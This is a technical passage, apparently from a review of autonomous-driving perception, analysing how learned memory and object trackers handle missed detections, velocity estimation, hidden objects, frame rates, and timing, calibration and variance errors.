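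Researchers usually measure a component's value with an ablation, in which they remove it, retrain the network and compare the scores. The table gives such comparisons for the four recent designs and for CogDriver, a model that also carries object queries forward. *CogDriver* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested this model on planned paths.

Mean overlap is the same ratio trackers use to match boxes, computed here between predicted and true regions and averaged over classes. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones.

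| System | Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Occ, Leng and colleagues | Mean overlap of labelled voxels | 37.4% | 42.1% |
| ForeSight, Papais and colleagues | Mean average precision | 0.361 | 0.463 |
| DREAM, Mandalika and Nambiar | Mean overlap of labelled lidar points | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| MindVLA-U1, Huang and colleagues | Rating of planned path, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.83 |
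| CogDriver, Liu and colleagues | Average error of planned path | 0.38 m | 0.34 m |

The rows use different tests, so their sizes are not comparable. All five favour memory, though, and the first three concern perception directly.

ForeSight's gain is the largest relative to its starting point. Passing queries forward, as StreamPETR does, raised precision from 0.361 to 0.440, and adding forecasts raised it to 0.463. Most of the gain is in ordinary detection. Even when nothing blocks the view, a network can find a distant or blurred car more reliably if it has already found it in an earlier frame.

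How a network stores the past also matters. Leng and colleagues started from FB-OCC, an existing network that stacks 16 past frames, and built ST-Occ, which uses a shared memory instead. Compared with a version with no history, stacking improved results by 1.7 percentage points and the shared memory by 4.7. ST-Occ needed only eight frames to match FB-OCC with 16.

The shared memory helped most with things that stay still. Overlap rose by 7.6 points for terrain such as grass and by 7.0 for pavements, but by 4.6 for cars, 4.1 for pedestrians and 2.0 for bicycles. We would expect this if correcting for the car's own movement is easier than correcting for the movement of others. These differences also mean that an average over all classes overstates the benefit for the road users a car most needs to avoid.

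ST-Occ's labels were also steadier, with 8.7% of occupied voxels changing class from one frame to the next, compared with 12.2% for FB-OCC. Steadier labels should mean fewer obstacles that flicker in and out of the planner's input. Accuracy improved as well, which matters because a network that held on to wrong labels would also score well on steadiness.

DREAM's result is less certain because the paper reports it inconsistently. Its ablation table gives the scores above, but the accompanying text gives 78.6% and 81.8%, about 20 points higher. The gain is about three points in both. Mandalika and Nambiar also compare DREAM with MemorySeg, an earlier network whose memory does keep positions. DREAM scores 3.4 points higher overall, and about two-thirds of that comes from two classes, moving trucks and other moving vehicles. MemorySeg does better on moving cyclists (74.4% to 70.3%), and the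 two are almost equal on moving pedestrians. This comparison gives little reason to think that a car can do without positions in its memory.

### Velocity

The simplest way to get velocity from camera images is to estimate an object's position separately in two frames and divide the change by the time between them. If each position has an independent error of typical size σ, and the frames are Δt apart, the error in velocity is about √2 × σ / Δt.

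With a position error of half a metre, two frames 27 milliseconds apart give a useless velocity estimate, with an error of about 26 metres a second. Spacing the frames half a second apart reduces the error to 1.4 metres a second, and fitting a straight line through five positions over two seconds reduces it to about 0.3, provided the object keeps a steady speed. A camera system therefore needs to observe an object for long enough to estimate its velocity, and sharpening a single image does little to make up for too short an observation.

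Published results fit this pattern. Papais and colleagues compare camera-based detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds each. All of these used the same image size and a similar network for processing images:

| Detector | Frames used | Average velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| PETRv2 | 2 | 0.44 m/s |
| BEVDet4D | 2 | 0.35 m/s |
| BEVPoolv2 | 9 | 0.28 m/s |
| StreamPETR | 4 | 0.26 m/s |
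| ForeSight | 4 | 0.26 m/s |
| SOLOFusion | 17 | 0.25 m/s |

Longer histories generally go with lower errors, but the benefit levels off. SOLOFusion uses 17 frames and is barely better than StreamPETR with four. Seventeen frames would do far better than four if position errors were independent and road users kept constant speeds, but neither holds in real traffic.

BEVFormer had a velocity error of 0.39 metres a second with four frames, although it used larger images and a bigger image-processing network. StreamPETR, with a similarly large network, had an error of 0.25. StreamPETR passes objects forward whereas BEVFormer passes a grid, but the detectors differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to that difference. The comparison doesn't include a single-frame detector, so it can't show how much the first past frame contributes.

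Forecasts seem to help a network detect objects more than they help it estimate velocity. ForeSight's forecasts raised precision from StreamPETR's 0.445 to 0.466 but hardly changed the velocity error.

In ForeSight's ablation, the network's forecasts over six seconds were off by an average of 1.05 metres when it was given a single frame, and by 0.74 metres when it also had memory and recycled forecasts. These figures count only the best of six forecasts for each object, and only objects that the network detected, so they understate the error a planner would face. They are still good evidence that past frames contain information about motion that the current frame lacks.

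### Hidden objects

Memory matters most in cases like the pedestrian behind the van, which the published tests cover least. The standard scoring for ST-Occ's benchmark counts only voxels that the cameras can currently see, so remembering or forgetting a hidden kerb doesn't affect a network's score.

Leng and colleagues therefore ran a second test that added voxels visible earlier in the drive but now out of view.

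| Network | Visible voxels only | With remembered voxels | With remembered voxels, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB-OCC | 39.1% | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| ST-Occ | 42.1% | 35.3% | 37.0% |

Both networks have access to past frames, yet both scores fell sharply when the test included hidden voxels. The second column mixes visible and hidden voxels, so accuracy on the hidden ones alone must be lower still. ST-Occ's memory gave it a 3.0-point lead over FB-OCC on visible voxels, but only a 1.6-point lead once hidden ones were included.

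Training mattered about as much as the design. When Leng and colleagues included hidden voxels in the training targets, FB-OCC gained 2.1 points and overtook the original ST-Occ. This makes sense because training only on visible voxels does little to make a network preserve the hidden ones. Adding hidden voxels slightly lowered ST-Occ's score on visible ones, from 42.1% to 41.6%.

The test left out moving objects, so it covers walls and pavements but not people. The evidence on hidden road users consists mainly of examples. Papais and colleagues show ForeSight detecting parked cars that other cars almost completely block, and tracking pedestrians within a crowd. Tesla's clip is another example. None of these examples shows what share of hidden pedestrians the network keeps track of, how far their estimated positions drift, or how often it keeps tracking someone who has already gone. An engineer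 would need those figures to decide how long a camera can safely go without seeing a pedestrian.

### Planned paths

The measured effect of memory on planning is small. Huang and colleagues tested MindVLA-U1 on recordings of rare and difficult situations from Waymo cars. Human raters had scored three possible paths for each situation, and each planned path received a score based on the closest rated path. Memory added 0.10 points on the ten-point scale, while further training that used the raters' scores as a reward added 0.37.

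One reason may be that the ablation removed only the model's memory of the scene. The model still received 16 past readings of the car's own position, speed and acceleration.

A version without streaming memory did worse when given four raw frames instead of one. Its rating fell from 7.69 to 7.61, and its average path error over five seconds rose from 2.15 to 2.53 metres. The researchers blame the large amount of repeated information in consecutive images. Separately, past frames can mislead a model that learns by copying human drivers.

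CogDriver's memory reduced the path error by 4 centimetres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.40%. The drop in collisions is four per 10,000 planned paths, which is weak evidence of a benefit without repeated training runs.

These tests were also open-loop, meaning that the software compared each planned path with a recorded drive, and the model's plans did not change the recording. If the model forgot a cyclist and planned to pull out too early, the next frame would still show the road from where the human driver went. Open-loop tests may therefore understate both the value of memory and the damage that faulty memory can do.

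### What engineers lose when they give up explicit tracks

A track stores labelled values. An engineer can read, for example, that a pedestrian is 12 metres ahead, with a typical position error of 0.5 metres, is moving left at 1.4 metres a second, and was last detected 0.6 seconds ago. The planner can use these values too, leaving more room when the error grows.

In a learned memory, the information about that pedestrian may be spread over hundreds of numbers with no fixed meaning. The network's output layers can turn some of it back into boxes and labels. Even when those layers output nothing, the stored numbers can still affect later frames. If the car brakes for nothing, engineers can't simply look up the faulty entry, so a contaminated memory is harder to diagnose.

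In Tesla's displays of its recurrent grid, some channels clearly followed the edges or centre lines of the road. That is reassuring about those channels, but a safety engineer would also need to know what the others contain.

Huang and colleagues criticise networks that convert camera images directly into paths, because the networks' internal features are "not explicit, inspectable, or reliably compositional". Their own system includes a language model, so it can describe the scene in words. However, their experiments suggest that a good description is weak evidence of a good plan, because the system can describe the scene badly and still plan well. When they replaced the language model with a version that had not been trained to follow instructions, one measure of answer quality fell by more than half, but the path rating fell only from 7.94 to 7.91.

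Uncertainty is harder to recover from a learned memory than content is. A Kalman filter's variance follows from stated assumptions, and engineers can check it against actual errors. ST-Occ is a partial exception among learned memories because it stores an uncertainty value for every voxel. In the examples that Leng and colleagues show, the value is higher for moving, hidden and unobserved voxels, as it should be. Taking uncertainty into account also raised the overlap score from 41.2% to 41.9%, which shows that the value is useful to the network. A planner would also need voxels with a stated 10% chance of error to be wrong about 10% of the time.

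It is also harder to predict how long a recurrent network will keep an object. Engineers set a tracker's reserved age, and a queue has a known length, but a recurrent network may keep one object for five seconds and drop another after half a second, depending on what it learned. Engineers can discover this only by testing many cases.

Explicit tracks also have drawbacks. Papais and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting movement from the same single-frame detector. A forecaster that relied on tracks had an average error of 2.83 metres, compared with 1.05 metres for one that worked directly from detections. The tracks contained matching mistakes, which carried through to the forecasts. Part of the gap arose because the track-based forecaster had been trained on perfect recorded tracks and had never encountered such mistakes. But real trackers do make them, and Tesla's trouble with its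 hand-tuned Occupancy Tracker suggests that tracking rules are hard to get right.

Some designs keep a readable record inside a learned system. The network that Lang and colleagues built to map roads stores a separate top-down image for each lane divider, road boundary and pedestrian crossing it is following. With M for the stored image, D for the newly detected one and c for the network's confidence, the update is:

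M(t) = (1 − β) × M(t−1) + β × c × D(t)

β controls how quickly new detections replace old ones. The software shifts each image to match the car's movement and deletes it when the network's tracking score for that element falls below a threshold. Engineers can display any of these images to see where the network places a crossing, and can change β or the threshold without retraining the rest. The record covers only those three kinds of road marking and edge, all of which are stationary.

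## How often and how reliably must a sensor see an object that the car remembers?

A car that remembers a cyclist doesn't have to detect them in every frame, but its tracker still needs several detections to start the track. Memory therefore loosens the sensor requirements for keeping track of an object much more than those for first detecting it.

### Confirming a new object

This example uses the earlier tracker settings, a hit count of six consecutive detections and a reserved age of 60 frames, at 30 frames a second. We write p for the probability that the detector finds the object in any one frame, and assume for now that detections are independent from frame to frame.

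Write E(M) for the average number of frames it takes to collect M detections in a row. The tracker first needs M − 1 in a row, which takes E(M − 1) frames, and then one more frame. With probability p, that frame completes the run. Otherwise the count returns to zero and the whole wait starts again. So:

- E(M) = E(M − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(M)
- solved for M detections: E(M) = (1 − p^M) / ((1 − p) × p^M)

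If the sensor detects the object in each frame with probability p = 0.5, one detection takes 2 frames on average, two in a row take 6, and three, four, five and six in a row take 14, 30, 62 and 126. Each extra detection that the rule requires roughly doubles the wait.

The same formula gives the average time before the tracker wrongly deletes a confirmed track if p is instead the probability of a miss and M is 60.

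| Chance of detection per frame | Average wait to confirm | Distance covered at 20 m/s | Average time until 60 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 frames (0.3 s) | 6 m | Longer than the age of the universe |
| 0.7 | 25 frames (0.8 s) | 17 m | Longer than the age of the universe |
| 0.5 | 126 frames (4.2 s) | 84 m | 2.4 billion years |
| 0.3 | 1,958 frames (65 s) | 1.3 km | 7 years |
| 0.1 | 1.1 million frames (10 hours) | 740 km | 3 minutes |

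A detector that finds an object in half the frames is more than good enough to maintain a track, but very poor at starting one. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. It also travels some distance while the tracker confirms the object, so it must start detecting a stationary obstacle from about 46 metres away if the per-frame detection probability p is 0.9, and from about 124 metres if p is 0.5. Detectors usually get worse with distance, so the less reliable detector must also work at a range where detection is harder.

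At low p, much of the wait comes from requiring consecutive detections. A tracker can instead accept an object after M detections in any N frames. With p = 0.5, ten frames contain at least six detections 38% of the time, but six in a row only 5% of the time. Under the six-in-ten rule, the average wait is at least 12 frames, the average time needed to collect six detections. It is at most 27 frames, the average if the tracker checks only separate blocks of ten. At 20 metres a second, the car travels between 8 and 18 metres on average during this wait, compared with 84 metres if the six detections must be consecutive.

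The looser rule also accepts more objects that don't exist. Suppose reflections cause a false detection at the same spot in one frame out of ten. The chance of six false detections in a row within ten frames is about 5 in a million, while the chance of false detections in any six of the ten is about 150 in a million, or about 30 times higher.

Neither rule filters out a false detection that persists. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a tracker that followed a non-existent object for 19 seconds, about 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 metres a second. A hit count high enough to reject that object would make the car ignore real objects for just as long.

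### How long a known object can go unseen

Once the tracker has confirmed an object, the limit on a gap comes from how far the object could have strayed from its predicted position. For the pedestrian behind the van, the possible error after t seconds is roughly:

error = e + u × t + ½ × a × t²

Here e is the position error at the last sighting, u is the error in the estimated walking speed, and a is the largest acceleration the pedestrian is likely to manage. With e = 0.2 metres, u = 0.3 metres a second and a = 2 metres per second squared, the error grows as follows:

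| Time unseen | Possible error | Share due to unknown acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.3 m | 13% |
| 0.5 s | 0.6 m | 42% |
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 67% |
| 2 s | 4.8 m | 83% |

The last row somewhat overstates the error, since a pedestrian doesn't keep accelerating for long. Once the pedestrian is running at full speed, the error grows in proportion to time rather than to time squared.

If the planner leaves a margin of D metres around the predicted position, it can tolerate a gap of:

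t = (√(u² + 2a(D − e)) − u) / a

A margin of 1.5 metres allows a gap of 1 second, or 30 frames, between sightings. Doubling the margin to 3 metres extends the gap to 1.5 seconds, but halving the position error from 0.2 to 0.1 metres adds only 0.04 seconds. How quickly a pedestrian can change speed matters more than the sensor's accuracy. If pedestrians can change speed at 4 metres per second squared, the 1.5-metre margin allows a gap of only 0.7 seconds.

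Vehicles hold their course better than pedestrians but can brake much harder. A car ahead that brakes at 8 metres per second squared ends up 1 metre closer than a constant-speed prediction would place it after half a second, 4 metres closer after one second and 16 metres closer after two. With a reserved age of 2 seconds, the tracker may keep a track well after its position has stopped being safe to rely on, so the planner needs the growing uncertainty in that position as well as the track.

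The car also loses braking distance if it drives on during a gap as though nothing were there. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* measures this loss by the highest deceleration the car would need, at any point while perception is missing the object, to avoid a collision. For a car doing 20 metres a second towards a stationary vehicle 60 metres away, a simple calculation that ignores reaction time gives 3.3 metres per second squared. After a one-second gap the figure is 5, and after two seconds it is 10, which is more than most tyres can deliver even on a dry road. A car that still has the track can start braking during the gap.

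*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the car temporarily stopped detecting the vehicle ahead and didn't keep a track of it. Gaps of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by 0.6 seconds on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected. Remembering the track would probably have prevented many of them, since a constant-speed prediction would have been only about 0.6 metres off even if the vehicle had braked at 8 metres per second squared throughout a 0.4-second gap.

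### What theory says about missing readings

In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues asked how many readings a Kalman filter can lose before its error grows without limit. They were considering wireless sensor networks, where messages go missing, but the mathematics also applies to a detector that misses objects. They assumed that each reading arrives with probability λ, independently of the others. The filter makes its usual correction when a reading arrives; otherwise it keeps its prediction, and the variance of its estimate grows. They derived this rule by treating a missing reading as one with infinite noise variance, which reduces the filter's gain to zero.

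Consider a single quantity whose error grows by a factor α in every cycle without a reading. Each miss multiplies the variance by α², and a miss happens with probability 1 − λ. The average variance stays finite only if (1 − λ) × α² is less than 1, so the critical arrival rate is:

λc = 1 − 1/α²

For α = 1.25, the formula gives a critical rate of 0.36. In a simulation with this α, Sinopoli and colleagues found that the error grew dramatically when 30% of readings arrived but not when 40% did. For a system with several linked quantities, the formula gives a lower bound on the critical rate if α is the largest growth factor.

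The formula applies to unstable systems, in which an error grows in proportion to its size. For an object moving at constant velocity, an error in estimated speed instead adds the same amount to the position error every cycle, so α is 1 and the critical rate is zero. Any detection rate above zero keeps the average error finite.

A finite error can still be far too large for driving. If the detector finds the pedestrian in 1% of frames, the average wait between detections is 3.3 seconds, and by then the possible error is about 12 metres. It reaches the planner's 1.5-metre margin after only one second. For road users, staying within the safety margin therefore takes much more frequent detections than keeping the filter's error finite.

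If misses are independent, even that limit is easy to meet. A detector that finds the pedestrian in half the frames has about a one-in-a-billion chance of missing them in 30 frames in a row. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that misses are independent.

### Misses that come in runs

A low sun can dazzle a camera for several seconds, so misses come in consecutive frames rather than scattered ones. Fog, a dirty lens and an unfamiliar type of vehicle also cause misses in a row. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that learned detectors are especially prone to this because they tend to repeat an error when they receive nearly the same input.

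The table shows how much the pattern of misses matters for a detector that finds an object in 90% of frames. It assumes that the detector has a fixed chance in each frame of switching between finding and missing the object.

| Average run of misses | A gap of at least 1 s occurs every | A gap of at least 2 s occurs every |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 frames (independent misses) | Practically never | Practically never |
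| 3 frames | 35 hours | 780 years |
| 10 frames | 71 seconds | 28 minutes |
| 30 frames | 27 seconds | 74 seconds |

All four detectors have the same average detection rate, so a test that reports only this average would rank them equally. With the third detector, the planner would exceed its one-second limit about once a minute.

But runs of hits and misses shorten the average wait for confirmation. If a detector finds an object in half the frames, and its hits and misses each come in runs averaging 30 frames, the average wait for six consecutive detections is 27 frames instead of 126. A shorter average wait doesn't mean that every object will be confirmed. A detector with a 90% average detection rate could always find nine kinds of object and never find the tenth. The tracker would confirm the nine quickly, but neither memory nor requiring fewer detections would help with the tenth.

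Wrongly assuming that missed detections are independent also makes a tracker drop objects too soon. Motro and Ghosh describe a distant dark car in a lidar recording that the detector missed for three frames in a row. Suppose the car had a 99.9% probability of existing before the misses, and a 95% chance of being detected in each frame if it did exist. If misses are independent, three in a row reduce the probability that it exists to 11%. The researchers then added a second hidden variable to each track, for whether the object is currently detectable. This time the probability fell only to 87.5%, so the tracker was more likely to link the next detection to the old track.

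Across ten recorded drives, the change raised the tracking accuracy score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong lidar detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. Modelling persistent false detections helped more, raising the scores from 81.4 to 86.6 and from 60.6 to 74.7.

Few published measurements show how long misses last. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) reports one for YOLOv3, a widely used camera detector, based on ten minutes of simulated driving. For both pedestrians and vehicles, the number of consecutive misses followed an exponential distribution, so short gaps were common and long ones increasingly rare. That shape alone doesn't show whether misses are correlated, since independent misses would produce nearly the same distribution. The average length of a gap would show this, as in the table above. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023)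 reviewed models of perception errors and found that most rely on private datasets, which prevents direct comparison.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the perception part of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, with a program that had every object's true position but switched at random between showing and hiding a vehicle. This let the researchers vary the detection rate and the length of the gaps separately. The simulated car had to follow that vehicle to a red light. Collisions became less common as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps had a much greater effect, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if each gap was short.

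A second experiment shows that detecting an object in every frame is not enough either. A pedestrian crossed the road illegally, and the program reported the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated them as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path, and did not brake. Frequent short interruptions did less harm when tracking the vehicle ahead, which was already in the car's path. A crossing pedestrian requires an unbroken track because the car has to predict where the pedestrian will go.

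Safety engineers therefore have to limit runs of misses as well as individual misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash, for a total of 14. If runs of misses average three frames, about one in 200 lasts that long, compared with one in four if they average ten frames.

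*The missing link* (2021) explains how a safety argument can derive the probability of such a sequence of misses from single-frame miss rates. The method needs a separate formula for each set of conditions, because rain, for instance, can change how errors in neighbouring frames are related. Multiplying the single-frame rate by itself 14 times would treat the errors as independent and give a misleadingly low probability.

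### How many frames a second a car needs

If a car can tolerate gaps, it may not need to process every frame from every camera. Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Zhuyi*, from Harvard and NVIDIA, built a method for calculating how many frames are enough at any given moment. For each nearby road user, it:

1. takes the positions, speeds and predicted paths of that road user and of the car
2. assumes a processing delay, starting at 1 second
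3. calculates how far the car would travel while it perceived and confirmed the danger, and then while it braked hard
4. checks whether the car would slow down enough within 90% of the available distance
5. shortens the delay by 33 milliseconds and tries again if it would not.

The longest delay that passes is the tolerable latency for that road user. Each camera has to run fast enough for the road user in its view with the shortest tolerable latency. If that latency is 167 milliseconds, the camera needs 6 frames a second. The calculation allows for a tracker that takes five frames to confirm an object.

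The researchers tested this with NVIDIA's driving software in nine simulated scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in or swerving away to reveal an obstacle. They also ran the software at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames a second to find the minimum rate that avoided a collision in each scenario. In five scenarios, 1 frame a second was enough. The hardest scenario needed 6 frames a second; in it, the car was traveling at 40 miles an hour when a vehicle ahead swerved away from a static obstacle. Zhuyi's estimates were always higher than the minimum rate, as they should be.

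Three cameras at 30 frames a second produce 90 frames each second. By Zhuyi's estimate, the car needed 32 of them, or 36%, at the most demanding moment in any scenario, and 3% in the easiest scenario. Side cameras often needed only 1 or 2 frames a second. Hsiao and colleagues also cite Suraksha, an earlier study that found 10 frames a second enough for a car with one camera in the scenarios it examined. Dickmanns's cars ran at a similar rate, 12.5 cycles a second.

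The frame rate a car needs depends heavily on its speed and the distance ahead. With 100 metres of clear road, 5 frames a second was enough even at motorway speeds. With 30 metres and a speed above 25 miles an hour, the car could need more than 15 frames a second, and in many such cases no frame rate would have prevented a crash.

These results are good evidence that a car can follow known objects with far fewer frames than its cameras deliver, but much weaker evidence about new objects. The calculation starts from road users already in the scene model, and Hsiao and colleagues left hidden objects, objects not yet detected and perception errors to future work. At 30 frames a second, six consecutive detections take at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres a second covers 4 metres. At 6 frames a second, they take at least 1 second, and the car covers 20 metres. At 2 frames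 a second, they take at least 3 seconds, and the car covers 60 metres.

A higher frame rate shortens the time needed to confirm an object only to the extent that each frame adds new evidence, and two images taken 33 milliseconds apart are nearly identical. Going from 30 to 60 frames a second would halve the confirmation time for an object that is easy to see, but might barely shorten it for one in fog.

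A car can also save computation by processing only part of each frame. Motro and Ghosh used their tracker to choose the third of the view that most needed checking, and ran their simpler detector only there. This more than doubled the detector's speed but lowered the tracking score from 74.7 to 72.4. Dickmanns's search windows had saved computation the same way, but Motro and Ghosh's method also used a map of where unseen vehicles might be, so it kept checking for new ones.

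### Tests with missing frames and cameras

The calculations so far concern trackers with explicit rules. To test neural networks, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) built the RoboBEV benchmark, described in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*. They corrupted images from the nuScenes dataset and tested 33 existing models on various tasks. The Frame Lost test drops frames at random with a probability of one-third, two-thirds or five-sixths, and the Camera Crash test removes two, four or five of the six cameras. Averaged over the three levels, each test removes 61% of the images.

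The table compares two detectors that use only the current frame with three that also use past frames. The score combines precision with errors in position, size, heading and velocity, and runs from 0 to 1. The figures in brackets are the share of the original score that remains.

| Detector | Uses past frames | All images | Frames lost | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | No | 0.42 | 0.26 (62%) | 0.29 (68%) |
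| PolarFormer | No | 0.46 | 0.28 (61%) | 0.31 (68%) |
| BEVFormer | Yes | 0.52 | 0.30 (58%) | 0.32 (61%) |
| Sparse4D | Yes | 0.54 | 0.26 (48%) | 0.29 (53%) |
| SOLOFusion | Yes | 0.54 | 0.35 (64%) | 0.38 (71%) |

Models with memory do not reliably degrade less than single-frame detectors. BEVFormer and Sparse4D lost a larger share of their scores. BEVFormer started from a higher score and still finished slightly ahead of the single-frame detectors, but Sparse4D lost nearly all of its advantage. SOLOFusion lost the smallest share and had the highest final score.

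SOLOFusion combines a short history with a long one of 16 frames, and using both seems to help when frames go missing. With both histories, it kept 64% of its score, compared with 56% with only the short history and 51% with only the long one, so a longer history does not necessarily make a model more robust to missing frames.

Xie and colleagues also measured how far BEVFormer's internal features strayed from those it computed with clean images. The error grew over a series of corrupted frames, because each one left traces in the memory that the network passed on to the next. But it stayed smaller than the error without past frames, so remembering good frames helped more than remembering bad ones hurt, at least over the short sequences they tested.

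That balance can change if the bad frames continue. In *ReSMap*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a network that maps lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings from six cameras and a stored satellite image. They trained it with and without a memory of past camera features, then replaced the images from some or all cameras with black ones. The scores are mean average precision.

| Cameras blacked out | Without memory | With memory |
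|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 54.9% |
| Front camera | 44.2% | 50.3% |
| Three front cameras | 42.6% | 45.1% |
| All six | 40.1% | 32.9% |

The version with memory scored higher as long as some cameras worked, though its lead shrank as more cameras went black. When every camera was black, it fell behind, losing 40% of its original score while the version without memory lost 15%. The same reversal appeared in a second set of drives, where the version with memory scored 75.8% against 67.4% with all cameras working, and 30.9% against 46.9% with none.

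Kim and colleagues traced part of the problem to the network's memory, which stored features from black images and blended them with features from the next black image, so the stored features were as useless as the current ones. The version with memory had also come to rely more on its cameras and less on the satellite image. The cameras were black throughout the test and the memory never held a good view, so the test doesn't represent a brief outage.

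A Kalman filter avoids this kind of contamination when it detects a missing reading, because a gain of zero leaves the prediction unchanged. A neural network needs some equivalent, such as a signal that marks the frame as invalid or a learned tendency to discount it. Training on damaged images alone is not enough. When Xie and colleagues added corrupted images to BEVFormer's training, its score with missing cameras rose only from 0.315 to 0.327. Another detector, PETR, improved more, from 0.235 to 0.276, after an early stage of training in which it had to reconstruct hidden parts of its input.

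*ModalPatch* (2026) is an add-on for detectors that use cameras and lidar. When data from one sensor is missing, it predicts the missing features from past frames. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is and gives uncertain ones less weight. Across several detectors, it improved mean average precision by 4.7% on average when 10% of the data was missing, and by 11.1% when 30% was. These gains suggest that memory is most useful to a network that can distinguish a missing frame from an empty road. However, we can't tell from a drop rate how long each outage lasts.

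## What information must come with each sensor reading?

A list of detected objects and their positions is enough to describe the scene at one moment. To correct a stored scene model with that list, software also needs to know when the sensor took the reading, where it was pointing, how large its errors are likely to be and which areas it could see. A mistake about any of these can affect later frames, because the model carries it forward.

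### When the sensor took the reading

A timing error misplaces an object by the error multiplied by the object's relative speed. If a car is closing on another at 20 metres a second, a 50-millisecond error misplaces the other car by 1 metre. Processing takes time, so a reading is usually already old when it arrives. If the software dates it by its arrival, the car ahead appears further away than it is.

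Averaging doesn't help if every reading is late by the same amount. A varying delay also makes the estimated speed wrong. Suppose two readings are 150 milliseconds apart but the software assumes 100. If the gap shrinks by 3 metres between them, the software computes a closing speed of 30 metres a second instead of 20.

A more accurate sensor needs a more accurate clock. If a lidar measures distance to within 5 centimetres, a timing error of 2.5 milliseconds adds another 5 centimetres of error at 20 metres a second. A timing error of 50 milliseconds adds 1 metre, which is 20 times the lidar's stated error. A tracker that rejects implausible matches may then fail to match the reading to the car's existing track and start a second track for the same car.

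A rotating lidar that sweeps ten times a second records its first and last points 100 milliseconds apart, during which a car at 20 metres a second moves 2 metres. One timestamp per sweep is therefore too coarse. Even frame-by-frame perception needs a time for each point or small group of points, so that the software can shift them all to a common moment.

Two sensors can also report different positions for the same object because their clocks differ. If a camera's timestamps are 100 milliseconds off from the lidar's, the two will place a cyclist crossing at 5 metres a second half a metre apart, and a van crossing at 15 metres a second 1.5 metres apart. The software may then place the van somewhere between the two positions, or track it as two vans.

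Readings can also arrive in the wrong order. Say a radar takes 50 milliseconds to produce its output and a camera's neural network takes 150. An image taken at time zero arrives at 150 milliseconds, but a radar reading taken at 80 milliseconds arrived at 130, so the scene model is already ahead of the image. The software can then:

- discard the image, which means discarding every image if the radar reports every 50 milliseconds
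- treat the image as current, which misplaces an object by 3 metres at a relative speed of 20 metres a second
- hold all readings until the slowest sensor has reported, which makes the whole scene model 150 milliseconds old
- return to the state it stored for time zero, correct that, and reapply the later radar readings.

The last option loses no information, but the software has to store recent states and readings and repeat some of its work. This takes little memory or computation with a Kalman filter, which stores only a few numbers for each object. A recurrent network would have to store copies of its whole grid and run several steps again. In either case, the software can go back to the right state only if the reading includes the time of measurement.

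### Where the sensor was pointing

Calibration determines each sensor's exact position and angle on the car. A one-degree error in the angle misplaces an object 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres, just as missing a one-degree turn of the car would.

A calibration error does something in a scene model that it can't do in a single frame, which is to create false movement. Suppose a camera points one degree to the side of where the software believes it points, and the car approaches a parked van at 20 metres a second. The van appears 0.87 metres out of place at 50 metres, but only 0.17 metres at 10 metres. Over those two seconds it seems to slide sideways by 0.7 metres. In general:

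false sideways speed = speed of approach × sin(angle error)

In this example, that gives 0.35 metres a second, a quarter of the walking speed of the pedestrian behind the van. A person standing still at the kerb could appear to be edging into the road. Frame-by-frame perception would misplace the person too, but it wouldn't compute a speed from the changing error.

Errors in the car's estimated movement build up the longer it remembers an object without seeing it. If the estimated heading drifts by a tenth of a degree per second, the remembered position of an object 50 metres away is off by 0.17 metres after two seconds out of view and by 0.87 metres after ten. New sightings correct the positions of visible objects, so the error mainly affects hidden ones. A car that must remember hidden objects for longer therefore needs better motion sensors.

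### How far to trust a reading

The correction step weights each reading by its variance, so a wrong variance can do more harm than a poor sensor. Take the earlier example of the car ahead, with a prediction variance of 4 and a sensor variance of 1. Suppose fog has raised the sensor's real variance to 16 but it still reports 1. The filter keeps its gain of 0.8, and the actual variance of the new estimate is:

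(1 − 0.8)² × 4 + 0.8² × 16 = 10.4

The typical error is now 3.2 metres, but the filter calculates it as 0.9. Ignoring the sensor would have been better, since the prediction alone had a typical error of 2 metres. With the correct variance of 16, the filter would have reduced the prediction's error slightly, to 1.8 metres.

Overstating the variance does less harm than understating it. If the real variance is 1 and the sensor reports 16, the actual variance of the updated estimate is 2.6, which is worse than the achievable 0.8 but still better than the prediction alone. Engineers who have to guess a sensor's variance should probably overestimate it.

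One number is rarely enough to describe the error in a sensor reading. A camera might locate a car 50 metres away to within 10 centimetres sideways but only to within 3 metres in distance. If the car is off to one side, both errors affect each of the scene model's coordinates, and the software needs the covariance of the coordinate errors to separate them.

### Whether the sensor could see the area

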